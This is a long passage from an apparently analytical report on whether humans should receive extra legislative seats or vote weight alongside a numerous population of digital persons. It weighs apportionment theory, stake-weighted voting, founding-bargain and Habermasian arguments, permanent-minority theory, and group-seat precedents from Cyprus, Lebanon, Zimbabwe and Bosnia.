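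In general, Koriyama and colleagues show that a unit's ideal weight is its population multiplied by the value one of its members would get from winning slightly more often. If that value stays the same however often the member wins, weights are proportional to population. If the constitution gives absolute priority to whoever wins least often, every unit gets the same weight.

The argument gives little support for over-representing a small human minority in a chamber of two blocs. Under proportional seats, the digital bloc always wins, and humans get their way only when they happen to agree with it, which is half the time. Letting humans win some disputes increases the total benefit only if the factor by which an extra win is worth more to a human than to a digital person exceeds the number of digital persons per human. With the square-root function, this factor is 1.41, so humans would get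 extra power only if they were more than 41% of voters. If they were 1%, the factor would have to exceed 99 (own arithmetic).

One could reach such a factor by treating the function as a measure of how much society dislikes inequality, an interpretation that Koriyama and his co-authors allow. Absolute priority for whoever wins least would then give humans half the votes. This moral premise is demanding, because a slight improvement for one human would outweigh equal losses for any number of digital persons. It also treats winning votes as the only thing that matters, although the people who win least may be rich and secure in other ways.

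The proof also assumes that opinions in different units are independent. Koriyama and his co-authors warn that the result would fail if opinions were correlated between units, and that several units which always agree should count as one large unit. They defend independence partly by arguing that coalitions in Europe shift. Large countries may oppose small ones on one issue, and rich countries may oppose poor ones on the next. Coalitions among humans and digital persons might not shift as much.

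They also recount an older derivation of the square root, by the economist Henri Theil, which does not depend on random voting. Theil supposed that a citizen's chance of finding "a willing ear" in parliament equals her unit's weight, w, so she must try 1/w times on average to succeed. Weights proportional to the square root of population minimise the average number of tries across all citizens. The evidence from elections does not count against this derivation, but it assumes that a delegation can listen to a million people as easily as to a thousand. If citizens had to share their delegation's attention, proportional weights would minimise the average number of tries (own derivation).

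### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes," and they reject the idea that democracy means equal power. A person's stake is the difference a decision makes to her interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not only as money. Strong feelings alone do not increase a person's stake.

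They argue that much existing practice already follows the principle. Towns decide local matters because outsiders have little at stake, and individuals decide what to believe because it mainly concerns them. Equal votes suit general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in national policy as a whole.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer three justifications for giving people power in proportion to their stakes. First, giving equal power to people with very unequal stakes fails to show equal respect, because it lets people who are barely affected overrule those who are deeply affected. Second, people have more control over their own lives if they have more say in what affects them most. The third justification is a theorem that if people vote according to their interests and each vote is weighted by its owner's stake, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. For example,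 suppose a measure would benefit 60 people by one unit each and harm 40 others by three units each. Equal votes would pass it by 60 to 40, but weighted votes would defeat it by 120 to 60. The weights can also give priority to people who are worse off.

The theorem concerns the votes people hold, not their power in Penrose's sense. An official setting the weights would need to know how much a decision mattered to each person, but not which option she preferred. The proposal is therefore less circular than it might seem, because people would still have to vote to reveal their preferences. But the weights must be worked out separately for each pair of options, because someone may have a lot at stake in one choice and almost nothing in the next. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that this would often be difficult and offer the principle as a general guide.

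The stakes principle fits poorly with a permanent bonus of human seats, because the bonus would apply to decisions about computer hardware as much as to decisions about food. Under the principle, humans would more naturally get extra weight on the questions that affect them most, and digital persons would get the same advantage on theirs. Where only humans had anything at stake, humans alone would decide, which requires separate jurisdictions rather than extra seats in a common chamber.

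The principle does protect humans against the claim that digital persons should get extra votes if they know far more than humans. John Stuart Mill similarly proposed extra votes for the educated. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme because expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, though experts may still try to persuade voters.

### Whether humans have more at stake

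On some questions they plainly would, such as air pollution, the food supply or the level of a basic income. But digital persons would have vital interests of their own, such as the price of electricity and the rules on deleting minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that competition might push wages down to what the newest machines need to survive, which could be too little for older digital minds as well as humans.

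They also give several reasons why a digital mind might have stronger interests than a human. A mind on fast hardware might think thousands of times faster than a human and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. A year's imprisonment, or a year's delay in getting help, could then matter far more to that mind than to a human. Digital minds might also be mature and capable of living for a very long time, yet face deletion within days unless someone paid to keep them running. If dying young is a great loss, they would have a strong claim to help.

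A given amount of resources might also support more digital life than human life. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life (own arithmetic). Shulman and Bostrom suggest more speculatively that engineered minds could feel pleasures beyond the human range. Natural selection would have favored especially intense pain, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. A designer of minds would not have to preserve that imbalance between pain and pleasure.

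If digital persons typically had ten times as much at stake as humans, the principle would give each of them ten times the weight. If humans made up 10% of voters, they would then hold 1.1% of the seats (own arithmetic). Weighting votes by stakes could therefore leave humans with far fewer seats than equal votes would.

These are possibilities, and some digital minds might have very little at stake. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that only wants there to be at least fourteen stars, which no legislature could prevent. It is also unclear how to compare the strength of different minds' preferences, since a person's choices show how much she wants one thing compared with another, but not how much she wants it compared with how much someone else does. One response is to give every mind's preferences equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom object that this could give a digital thermostat as much weight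 as a complex mind. Equal weight would be more reasonable among beings who all qualify as persons, but it would lead back to equal votes and give humans no extra seats.

Humans would have a better claim to extra weight if they were worse off. The version of the theorem that gives priority to the worse off counts the same gain for more when it goes to them. Poor humans among flourishing digital persons could therefore get extra weight even if their interests were no stronger. But this weight would depend on their circumstances and not on their being human, so a rich human would not get it, and a digital person facing deletion might deserve more of it than most humans.

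## Founding bargains and the standing of member peoples

Arguments from influence and stakes depend on voters' current situation, but two other arguments depend on how a union began. According to the bargain argument, small units deserve extra seats because they joined on that condition. According to the membership argument, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed for the European Union, citizens founded the Union both as individuals and as members of peoples, and a fair division of seats should respect both roles.

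### The bargain argument

The bargain argument has four premises:

1. The units existed before the union and could govern themselves without it.
2. The smaller units would not have joined without extra seats.
3. The terms were fair to everyone they would bind.
4. A fair bargain binds the people who later inherit the union.

If all four are true, a Pennsylvanian who objects to Delaware's two senators wants to keep what her state gained from the deal without accepting what it conceded in return.

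The thirteen founding states had their own governments before 1787. It is harder to know whether the small ones would have stayed out of the union, because some of the threats delegates made at the Convention were bluffs. Even a sincere refusal would explain why the large states gave way without making the terms fair.

Another part of the same package, the rule for counting enslaved people when dividing seats in the House of Representatives, shows the difference. The rule counted each state's free population plus three fifths of the people it held in slavery. William Davie of North Carolina had told the Convention on 12 July that his state would never join if enslaved people were counted at less than three fifths, so southern delegates could present this rule, too, as a condition of union. Enslaved people could not vote, and the extra seats strengthened the states that enslaved them. A state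 with 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved residents counted as 420,000, which gave its free residents 1.4 times the representation of free people in a state without slavery (own arithmetic).

Article V protected both equal votes in the Senate and part of the bargain over slavery. It ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. The Fourteenth Amendment replaced the three-fifths rule in 1868, and hardly anyone now thinks this cheated the southern states of something they had fairly bargained for.

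Defenders of the Senate can reply that the large states had delegates at the Convention who were free to refuse, while enslaved people had none. This is a good defense of the Senate, but it weakens the case for over-representing humans. If humans wrote a constitution before any digital persons existed, the digital persons whose votes it discounted would have had no delegates either. They would be far better off than enslaved Americans, since they would have votes and a person's rights, but like them they would have had no part in the agreement.

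### States that joined later

Thirty-seven states joined the United States on terms others had written. One can treat each admission as a fresh agreement, because most of these states applied to join and knew the rules. Many also gained at first from equal votes in the Senate. California, for example, had only about 93,000 counted residents in 1850.

But the usual alternative to statehood was to remain a territory, whose residents had to obey federal law without electing voting members of Congress. People who must choose between a small share of power and none will usually take the small share. Likewise, if digital persons accepted a discounted vote because they would otherwise have had none, their acceptance would show only that they preferred it to exclusion.

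No Californian alive today applied for statehood. Thomas Jefferson raised the general problem in a letter to Madison in September 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution should lapse after that time. Madison replied that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens from the dead, and tacitly consent to laws they leave in place. His reply is more convincing if the living can change what they inherited. Under Jefferson's reasoning, a digital population that doubled every month would need a new constitution very often, because half its members would be new after one month.

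The European Union has a better claim than the United States to its members' present consent. Habermas (2012) points out in *Die Krise der EU im Lichte einer Konstitutionalisierung des Völkerrechts* that ordinary changes to the EU's treaties need the agreement of every member state, and that any state may leave. Germany therefore had to agree to the present rules and can withdraw if it finds them intolerable. Humans and digital persons would find it much harder to leave each other, because they would share a planet, its power supply and perhaps their employers.

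An agreement might bind copies of the person who made it more strongly than it binds human descendants. A digital person copied after her original had accepted a lower voting weight would remember accepting it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI may share responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what she did years ago. If the original had a real choice, there would be a better case for holding the copy to the agreement than for holding a delegate's great-grandchild to one the delegate made. That argument would not apply to newly designed minds, who would not remember agreeing.

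### Consent by design

Humans existed before digital persons, so they satisfy part of the bargain argument's first premise. The premise about joining fits them less well. If Delaware had refused to enter a union with Pennsylvania, both would still have existed. Humans, by contrast, would be refusing to create digital persons except on terms that favoured humans, and digital persons could not reject those terms before they existed.

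A digital person could have a complaint about a reduced vote even if her life is good and she would never have lived without those terms. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar case, in which a couple have a child only because a rich man will pay them for a slave. Enslaving the child wrongs him, even if his life is worth living and he would not otherwise have existed. A reduced vote is a much smaller burden than slavery, but we would not let parents halve their daughter's vote on the ground that they would otherwise have remained childless.

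Designers could build digital persons who sincerely approved of the human advantage. Shulman and Bostrom think a lasting privilege for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, and that the case for it would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed it. But they ask whether engineering that endorsement would be wrong in itself. Few people object when families and schools try to pass on values such as respect for parents. Editing a child's genes to set her dispositions would be more controversial, partly because it would bypass her own mind and will.

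Shulman and Bostrom see two differences in the digital case. A programmer has to give the mind some preferences, so there may be no default for her to leave alone. It might also be possible to build a mind in which the engineered preference conflicted with nothing else, whereas a human with an implanted loyalty might feel guilty or sacrifice too much for it.

These differences may show that the design does not harm the mind, but they do not make its approval evidence that the terms are fair. A designer who could make minds content with a tenth of a human's vote could presumably make them content with none, so they would approve whatever terms the designer chose. Bostrom and Shulman hold that informed consent cannot reliably protect AIs, even those as capable as human adults, when someone has engineered that consent. They add that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself to form "an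 enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers.

Designed approval would also make extra seats largely unnecessary, because humans would be safe under equal votes if most digital voters reliably wanted to protect them. The seats would matter only if that support failed, and by then humans could no longer cite digital persons' consent.

### A compromise made in advance

Shulman and Bostrom offer another argument for protecting humans, one that does not depend on digital persons' consent. They compare three ways of dividing a future civilisation's resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries could get everything, or humans could get 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest.

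Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would consider the division that gives humans 0.01% about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Someone who cared about ordinary human interests might find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the total astronomically larger than today's wealth. If each extreme were equally likely without a compromise, and each person saw no value in the other's preferred extreme, the gamble would be worth 50% of the ideal to each. The compromise would be worth about 99.99% to the first person and at least 90% to the second (own arithmetic).

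This is a better foundation than the bargaining of 1787, because the compromise could be fair to digital persons even though they were absent when it was made. If they honoured it later, they would give up one part in ten thousand of what they could otherwise have. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a theory which sets each side's share by its bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Such a theory would also protect humans poorly in the long term, because their claim would shrink as their power did.

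The compromise leaves the size of the human share open. The minimums that Bostrom and Shulman consider plausible include a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or less than 0.001% in total for everyone now alive (own arithmetic). With less confidence, they also include a share such as 10% for humanity as a whole.

A bigger difficulty is that votes are harder to divide than resources. A 0.01% share of resources might make every human rich, but 0.01% of a chamber of 720 is less than a tenth of one seat (own arithmetic). Humans would need a veto to defend their resources by voting. But with a veto over all legislation, they could take far more than 0.01% of resources from digital persons through the kind of extortion that Madison feared. The reasoning behind the compromise therefore supports, at most, a veto over changes to the human share.

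Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to enforce such a compromise once the digital minds existed, even if it had looked attractive beforehand. They compare it to the common view that we may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But these examples justify spending money on humans rather than giving them extra votes. Elderly people have one vote each, and by convention the British monarch does not vote.

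Bostrom and Shulman also give reasons both for and against making protections permanent. If wars, revolutions and expropriations remained as frequent as in the past, but at the pace of digital life, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a digital society ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one upheaval per century by its own clock, an upheaval would occur about every five weeks of human time (own arithmetic). They therefore think human security requires extremely stable protections. They describe "treaty bots", AIs that could enforce an agreement permanently. But they note that such AIs could enforce tyranny as well as minority rights, and warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the will to reverse them.

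The bargain argument therefore supports a temporary guarantee at most. Humans would take a real risk by sharing power with a population that could soon outnumber them, and a narrow veto would burden digital persons little while both sides learned how serious the risk was. If experience showed that humans were safe, this reason for the guarantee would disappear. If they were still in danger, they could ask for an extension, but they would have to justify it by the danger and not by an agreement that digital persons had no chance to refuse. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, perhaps after the need for them has passed. Digital persons who had lived with a reduced vote might have a similar claim.

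### Habermas's two roles

The membership argument starts from individuals who have two roles, so it does not need a bargain between separate parties. Each European is a citizen of the Union and also belongs to a national people, such as the French or the Maltese. Habermas imagines that a properly constituted convention founded the Union, with the same individuals taking part in both roles. He calls this a *pouvoir constituant mixte*, or mixed founding power. As Union citizens, they wanted a democracy that could act across borders, and as members of national peoples, they wanted to preserve the states that already protected their rights.

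*Citizen and State Equality in a Supranational Political Community* (Habermas 2017) applies this idea to the European Parliament, where the unequal allocation of seats appears to sacrifice the equality of citizens to the equality of states. Habermas argues that the two do not conflict if the same people founded the Union both as its citizens and as citizens of their own states, and had reasons to want both kinds of equality. Malta's extra seats would then be something both Germans and Maltese could will, rather than a favour from the Germans.

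No such convention ever met. Habermas acknowledges that political elites built the Union through treaties between states, and he presents his account as a reconstruction of how its citizens could have founded it. He calls this method *rational reconstruction*, and *Suprastaatliche Verfassungspolitik und die Methode der rationalen Rekonstruktion* notes that scholars disagree about what it involves. At best, the method can show that citizens would have had good reasons to accept the rules. This could help humans, who have no actual agreement with digital persons either, but only if there were similar reasons to accept their over-representation.

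Habermas's main reason for preserving the states is that they guarantee a level of justice and freedom that their citizens rightly want to keep. He gives less weight to national culture, which he argues a European federal state could protect by leaving suitable decisions to lower levels of government. His reasoning does little to defend the present US Senate, because he thinks that a federal state is founded by its citizens as a single body, and that the United States had become such a state by the Second World War at the latest.

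Even in Europe, the argument does not clearly justify unequal seats in the Parliament. In his 2012 essay, Habermas describes citizens as influencing European law in two ways, as Union citizens through the Parliament and as members of national peoples through the Council. In *Democracy in Europe* (2014), he proposes that every European law should need the approval of both bodies. If the Council already represents the peoples, the Parliament could represent citizens equally without neglecting either role. Giving small states extra seats in the Parliament seems to count membership of a people twice.

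Habermas's critics object to other parts of the argument. Achenbach (2017), in *The European Parliament as a Forum of National Interest*, raises an objection about transnational party groups on legal, empirical and normative grounds. Eriksen (2019), in *Founding Democracy in the European Union*, argues that the treaties have already created a single European citizenry, distinct from the national ones, and that the idea of originally shared sovereignty risks "pre-empting democracy". A similar worry would apply to a constitution that treated humans and digital persons as two founding peoples forever, because their descendants and successors could never decide together to become one.

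### Whether humanity is a people

Humans would need more than a common biology to be a people in Habermas's sense. The French have a state whose courts and parliament protect their rights, and they could lose some of that protection by handing the state's powers to the Union. Humanity has no such state, and nobody votes or pays taxes as a member of humanity. The United Nations is an association of 193 nation states, and according to a review of Habermas's book *The Crisis of the European Union*, he considers a world state neither desirable nor feasible.

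The existing peoples could include both humans and digital persons. A digital person might work for the tax office in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and have Portuguese nationality. The Portuguese state would protect her rights as it protects those of her human colleagues, and she would have the same reason as they do to want that state preserved. On Habermas's account, she would belong to the Portuguese people, while a human in Peru would not.

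An argument from community could favour a digital colleague over a distant human. Most states help their own citizens more than they help poorer foreigners, and one might defend a preference for humans in the same way, by appealing to closer social ties. But Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could have such ties too, if they worked as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and that we may be closer socially to these AIs than to human strangers on the other side of the globe.

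Humans share a way of life, with bodies, childhood and old age, that a digital majority might not understand. This is a reason to let humans run their own schools and hospitals, as a federal state lets its regions look after their own traditions. On Habermas's reasoning, this shared way of life would not by itself entitle them to a founding people's share of power over everything else.

One possible reply is that today's states are human communities whose present citizens may set conditions for newcomers. Countries faced a milder version of this question whenever they extended the vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to most men at 21 but only to women who were at least 30 and met further conditions, largely because women would otherwise have been a majority of the electorate. Parliament ended the difference ten years later. The unequal ages may have made the reform easier to pass, but few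 people now believe that men were entitled to remain the majority because they had the vote first. Digital citizens who joined an existing people could object to a human advantage on the same grounds, although their numbers might grow far faster.

The membership argument, like the Lisbon judgment, would help humans much more if they kept their own governments and shared only some decisions with digital communities. A human community could then claim extra seats for as long as its government protected its members' rights, possibly permanently. Its claim would rest on being a small self-governing people, so a small digital community would have the same claim against a large human one.

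## Permanent minorities and over-representation by group

Humans might claim extra seats because they would otherwise lose every time. A permanent minority is a group that loses most of the votes that matter to it and has no prospect of joining a majority. Its members can speak, stand for office and vote like anyone else, but they rarely get what they want by voting. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, argues that these people have less power than others even when their votes count equally, so giving their votes more weight could make a democracy more equal.

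### Whether equal votes give equal power

Abizadeh's article *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) rejects the view that federalism and other limits on majorities are departures from democracy. One of his arguments is that majority rule gives voters equal power, and as much of it as possible, when they decide a question directly. When separate constituencies elect representatives, equalizing voters' power often conflicts with maximizing it, so he thinks majoritarians cannot defend representative government by appealing to equality. A blog post, *Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* (2021), replies that the conflict comes from dividing voters into units, not from representation itself. The reply seems right, since proportional representation in one undivided constituency would largely avoid the conflict. Humans could still be a permanent minority under that system.

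His more important argument concerns what he calls the power of numbers. Penrose measured a voter's power by how often her vote decides the result. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh objects that people can help bring about a result without deciding it. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, both help to kill him, even though either shot alone would have killed him. Abizadeh therefore gives every voter on the winning side partial credit, which shrinks as that side grows. If the calculation reflects how people tend to vote, someone who usually agrees with most other voters can expect far more credit than someone who usually disagrees with them. He gives Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of people who have less power despite having equal votes.

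He would compensate a group that keeps losing only if it is a permanent minority, meaning that its members' shared preferences come from their position in society, such as their language, race or class. Bolsheviks lose because few people share their opinions, and he thinks equality does not require compensating them for that. Humans would probably qualify as a permanent minority, since having a body gives a person interests in food, land and clean air whatever her politics.

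Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, agree that permanent minorities have a complaint, but doubt that it concerns individual power. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters who repeatedly vote on white supremacy, always along racial lines. A white voter gets a little credit for the result by voting yes, and would get none by voting no. A Black voter who votes no gets no credit, but she would get almost exactly as much as he does if she voted yes. He is luckier than she is because he prefers the vote that contributes to the result.

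Abizadeh could answer that if this white voter had opposed white supremacy, whatever changed his mind would have changed other white voters' minds too, so he would still have won. Ingham and Kolodny reject such reasoning because it supposes a different past to explain a different choice. In their example, Jones prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. If he prayed, it would probably rain, since he would be praying because of the forecast, but he has no power over the weather.

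They also describe a minority voter who loses often but has more power than her constant opponents by Abizadeh's own measure. Two members of a five-person electorate always oppose her, and the other two side with her in, say, a third of the votes, so she loses two votes out of three. She wins by three to two, when every vote on the winning side is decisive, while her constant opponents win by four to one, when none is. At that rate of support, either choice she could make has a larger expected effect than the same choice made by one of those opponents (own arithmetic from their formulas).

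Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) has since defended a broader idea of power, which includes getting what one wants without acting. A mafia boss whose henchmen anticipate his wishes is more powerful than one who must give orders. Abizadeh tests for power over an outcome by asking whether it would come about if the person favoured it. The boss passes because his henchmen respond to his wishes. The white voters in Ingham and Kolodny's example do not respond to one another. If one of them had wanted a different result, the others would still have voted yes. Each is in much the same position as Jones, so the objection appears to survive.

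Ingham and Kolodny suggest three other explanations of the minority's complaint, without choosing between them, and each would call for a different remedy. If Black voters object to the oppressive policies, constitutional rights might be enough. If they object to never getting their way, they need to win sometimes, which could mean extra seats or a government of their own for some matters. If they object that white people as a group have more power than Black people as a group, equality would require giving Black votes a great deal of extra weight. But they suggest that power between groups may matter especially in societies with a history of injustice between those groups. Humans could hardly cite such a history against digital persons, who might well be able to cite one against humans.

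### Losing to a well-meaning majority

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a better account of what permanent minorities lose. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he derives both the authority of democracy and its limits from a principle he calls public equality. An assembly that gives every citizen an equal say treats them all as equals, which gives them a reason to obey its laws. The same principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, so the assembly has no authority to take those away.

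Christiano also treats persistent minorities as a problem for democratic authority, and distinguishes them from victims of tyranny. A majority that sincerely tries to treat a minority well may still disagree with it about what good treatment is. Indigenous peoples in modern states have often been in this position. People have an interest in living in a society that makes some sense to them, and those who lose every vote live in one that others have designed.

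Humans could have this complaint even if digital persons were generous. A digital majority might pay every human a large pension, then rewrite the law every week because its members could read the new version in seconds. It might move public services out of buildings that no digital person entered. Humans would be comfortable and safe but would no longer understand the society they lived in. Rights and pensions do not fully answer this complaint, because it is about having some influence over how people live together.

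Abizadeh's argument does not show that the remedy for a permanent minority must be extra seats, or how many it would need. Federalism, Abizadeh's leading example, gives a minority a government it controls and leaves the majority in charge elsewhere. French-speaking Canadians depend far more on Quebec's control of its schools and civil law than on extra seats in the federal Parliament.

### The majoritarian reply

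*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* takes a harder line, arguing that democracy is simply the way a people gets what most of it wants, and that it does not guarantee minorities good treatment. Minorities may be justified in resisting, but not in the name of democracy. Much of this disagreement is about what "democracy" means. Humans who wanted extra seats would need to show that the seats were fair, but would not need to settle whether the result was democratic.

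A more serious worry is that a minority with extra weight will use it to govern everyone else. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt accept that democracy needs some protection from majorities. In *When Should the Majority Rule?* they separate kinds of protection that people often lump together. Some protect individual rights, and others protect ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Seats based on territory protect rural interests. Still others protect minorities that are already very powerful, such as armies, monarchies or religious authorities. In *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), a reply to a critic, they object to institutions that systematically let partisan minorities thwart or rule over electoral majorities, including extreme malapportionment in federations.

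An argument based on permanent minorities counts against the Senate, at least in its present form. The small states that the Senate favours often vote against one another, so their residents are not a permanent minority. Black Americans, the group Abizadeh names first, lose voting weight under the Senate's apportionment.

The argument would apply much better to humans facing a united digital majority, but nobody could be sure in advance that the majority would be united. Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, argues that everyone has several identities, so people who belong to a minority in one respect belong to majorities in others. If a country holds frequent referendums, he thinks, no identity group will lose all of them. He offers this solution only under certain conditions, and it would be little help to a group that won votes on parking but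 lost every vote on its language.

Still, a human nurse and a digital nurse might vote together on hospital budgets, while human landlords and human tenants voted against each other. Records of how often most humans ended up on the losing side, and on which subjects, would show whether humans had become a permanent minority. Anyone writing a constitution before any digital person had voted would have no such records and would have to assume an answer.

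### Places and kinds of people

The Senate and the European Parliament allocate seats by place, whereas a system that reserved seats for humans would allocate them by kind of person. A German who moves to Malta can vote there in European elections without becoming Maltese, and her vote then has the same weight as a Maltese voter's, but a digital person's vote would have the lower weight wherever she lived and whatever she did.

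A place also contains many kinds of people, so candidates for its seats have a reason to seek support from everyone who lives there. Malta's extra seats go to rival parties, and Wyoming's two senators represent its ranchers and its teachers, including those who voted against them. If only humans could vote for a seat, candidates could ignore digital persons and might win more votes by frightening humans about them.

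Rules that weight votes by residence and rules that weight them by the kind of person voting also differ in what they imply about the people with less weight. The European rule does not treat Germans as lesser people, because the same German's vote would count for more if he lived in Malta. A rule based on kind is much harder to interpret innocently. A digital person would know that the law counted her for less because of what she was, and so would everyone she dealt with. This does not settle whether the rule is wrong, but it means that acceptance of the Senate is little evidence of whether people would, or should, accept extra seats for humans.

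The distinction between over-representing places and over-representing groups has limits, because extra seats for a place also favour any group concentrated there. *The New Countermajoritarian Difficulty* argues that the Senate and the Electoral College help a shrinking white, conservative and exurban minority to keep substantial control of the national government. A constitution could similarly favour humans without mentioning them, by giving extra seats to districts without data centres, but digital persons would be entitled to treat this as over-representation of humans as a group.

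Some kinds of group are also easier to join than others. A person can convert to another religion or describe her ethnicity differently, though she may have to betray her beliefs or misrepresent herself. Between humans and digital persons, it might be possible to switch in only one direction, because a human whose mind moved to a computer would become digital and lose her extra voting weight.

### Four constitutions that gave seats to groups

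Several countries have assigned seats by ethnicity, race or religion. These arrangements are closer precedents for human seats than the Senate is, and the table compares four of them. Bosnia's population shares come from its 2013 census, as reported in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). The other population shares are rough. Relative weight, calculated for this report, compares the favoured group with everyone else in the country.

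| Chamber | Favoured group | Share of people | Share of seats | Relative weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, House of Representatives, 1960 | Turkish Cypriots | about 18% | 30% | about 2 | Seats empty since the 1960s |
| Zimbabwe, House of Assembly, 1980 | White people | about 3% | 20% | about 8 | Abolished in 1987 |
| Lebanon, parliament, since the Taif agreement of 1989 | Christians | perhaps a third | 50% | about 2 | Still in force |
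| Bosnia, House of Peoples, since 1995 | Croats | 15.4% | 33.3% | 2.7 | Still in force |

These weights would still leave a small human minority with few seats. If humans were 1% of voters, a relative weight of 2 would give them 2% of the seats, and Zimbabwe's weight of 8 would give them 7.5% (own arithmetic). Anyone who cites these cases to support a large human share has to rely on the guaranteed percentage of seats and ignore the relative weight per person.

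When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, its House had 35 members elected by Greek Cypriots and 15 elected by Turkish Cypriots. The Turkish Cypriot vice-president could veto decisions on foreign affairs and defence, and tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek and the Turkish members. Eight Turkish Cypriots could therefore defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported, and in 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax legislation. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments, some of which would have removed these vetoes. Fighting broke out the following month, and the Turkish Cypriot members stopped attending and their seats have been empty since.

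The extra seats alone do not explain the conflict. Makarios objected mainly to the vetoes and to quotas in the public service, and many Greek Cypriots had wanted union with Greece instead of an independent state. The 15 minority members needed the vetoes to stop the other 35, but the vetoes also let them bring the government to a halt. The case suggests that a small human delegation would face the same awkward choice between being outvoted and being able to halt the government.

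Lebanon's arrangement has lasted longer. Before the civil war of 1975 to 1990, Christians had six seats for every five held by Muslims, a ratio dating from when Christians were thought to be the majority. The Taif agreement made the shares equal. Nobody can calculate the relative weight of Christian and Muslim votes exactly, because the state has not held a census since 1932. One reason is that everybody expects a census to show fewer Christians. A group with a fixed share of seats has a motive to prevent a count, so if humans and digital persons had to count each other, a human government that held half the seats might find reasons to delay it.

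Lebanese voters choose among all the candidates in their district, whatever their own religion, so a Christian member may owe her seat to Muslim voters. The same can happen in elections to Bosnia's three-member presidency, because voters in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, one of the country's two main parts, can vote for either the Bosniac or the Croat member. Croat parties have complained that Bosniac votes elected the Croat member Željko Komšić. The Federation has more than three Bosniacs for every Croat, so about a third of the Bosniacs could outvote all the Croats in the race for the Croat seat.

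If humans were 1% of voters and everyone voted on who filled the human seats, slightly more than 1% of the digital voters could outvote all the humans combined (own arithmetic). Human candidates could then win those seats without human support. An effective guarantee would therefore require the two groups to vote in separate elections, which would divide them more sharply.

### The Strasbourg cases

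Bosnia's constitution bars anyone outside its three "constituent peoples", the Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs, from the House of Peoples and the presidency. The constitution came out of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. It gives each of the three peoples five of the House's fifteen seats and a veto over decisions that threaten its vital interests. Everyone else is classed as "Others", a category that includes members of smaller minorities and people who decline to choose a group, for instance because their parents came from different ones.

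The rules also require the Bosniac and Croat members to come from the Federation and the Serb members to come from Republika Srpska, the other main part of the country. A Serb in the Federation therefore cannot stand, and neither can a Bosniac in Republika Srpska. On the 2013 figures, the two restrictions together affect about 390,000 people, or 11% of the population (own arithmetic, including children). After the 2022 elections, no party held seats in more than one of the three groups, which suggests that the system gives politicians little reason to seek support outside their own group.

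Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion before the European Court of Human Rights. In *Sejdić and Finci* (2009) the Court ruled in their favour. It accepted that the rules had served a legitimate aim in 1995, because peace had required the consent of the three peoples who were fighting. But it found no objective and reasonable justification for still excluding everyone else, and pointed out that power can be shared without completely excluding other communities. Bosnia has not changed the rules, although the Court has repeated its finding in several later cases.

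Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist and an adviser to Komšić, brought a case in 2022 as a voter rather than a candidate, complaining that the ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the people he preferred. In August 2023, a Chamber ruled six to one that the rules discriminated against him. In June 2025, the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber, whose decisions are final, declared his case inadmissible.

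The Grand Chamber rejected Kovačević's application on two grounds. It found that he had abused his right to apply by making unfounded and offensive accusations against the Court's president and others, and that his official web page contained deceptive information about his ethnicity. It also found that he did not count as a victim, because he had not shown a direct enough link between the rules and any harm to him as a voter. The judges regarded his application as a general attack on Bosnia's constitution.

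Both grounds concern whether the Court should hear the case, so the ruling does not declare Bosnia's system fair or overturn *Sejdić and Finci*. A case note from Law and Pluralism, a university research site, interprets the judgment as a reminder that the Court cannot redesign a state's institutions without a genuine individual case. A 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog criticizes the judgment for leaving several things uncertain, including how strictly the Court will now examine second chambers.

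Kovačević relied mainly on the right to vote, whereas Sejdić and Finci had relied on the right to stand (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). A digital person whom the law barred from every seat in a chamber would be in Sejdić's position and would have a very strong objection. If she could stand for most of the seats but her vote had a lower weight, she would have a harder case to bring, at least under this Court's rules. The difficulty of suing would not make the lower weight just.

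A constitution with one set of seats for humans and another for digital persons could also leave some people in neither group, like the "Others" in Bosnia's constitution. It would have to classify a human who had replaced half her brain with hardware, or a mind that combined memories from both kinds of person. If such people could hold no seat, *Sejdić and Finci* would be the obvious precedent against excluding them.

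### Vulnerable minorities and former rulers

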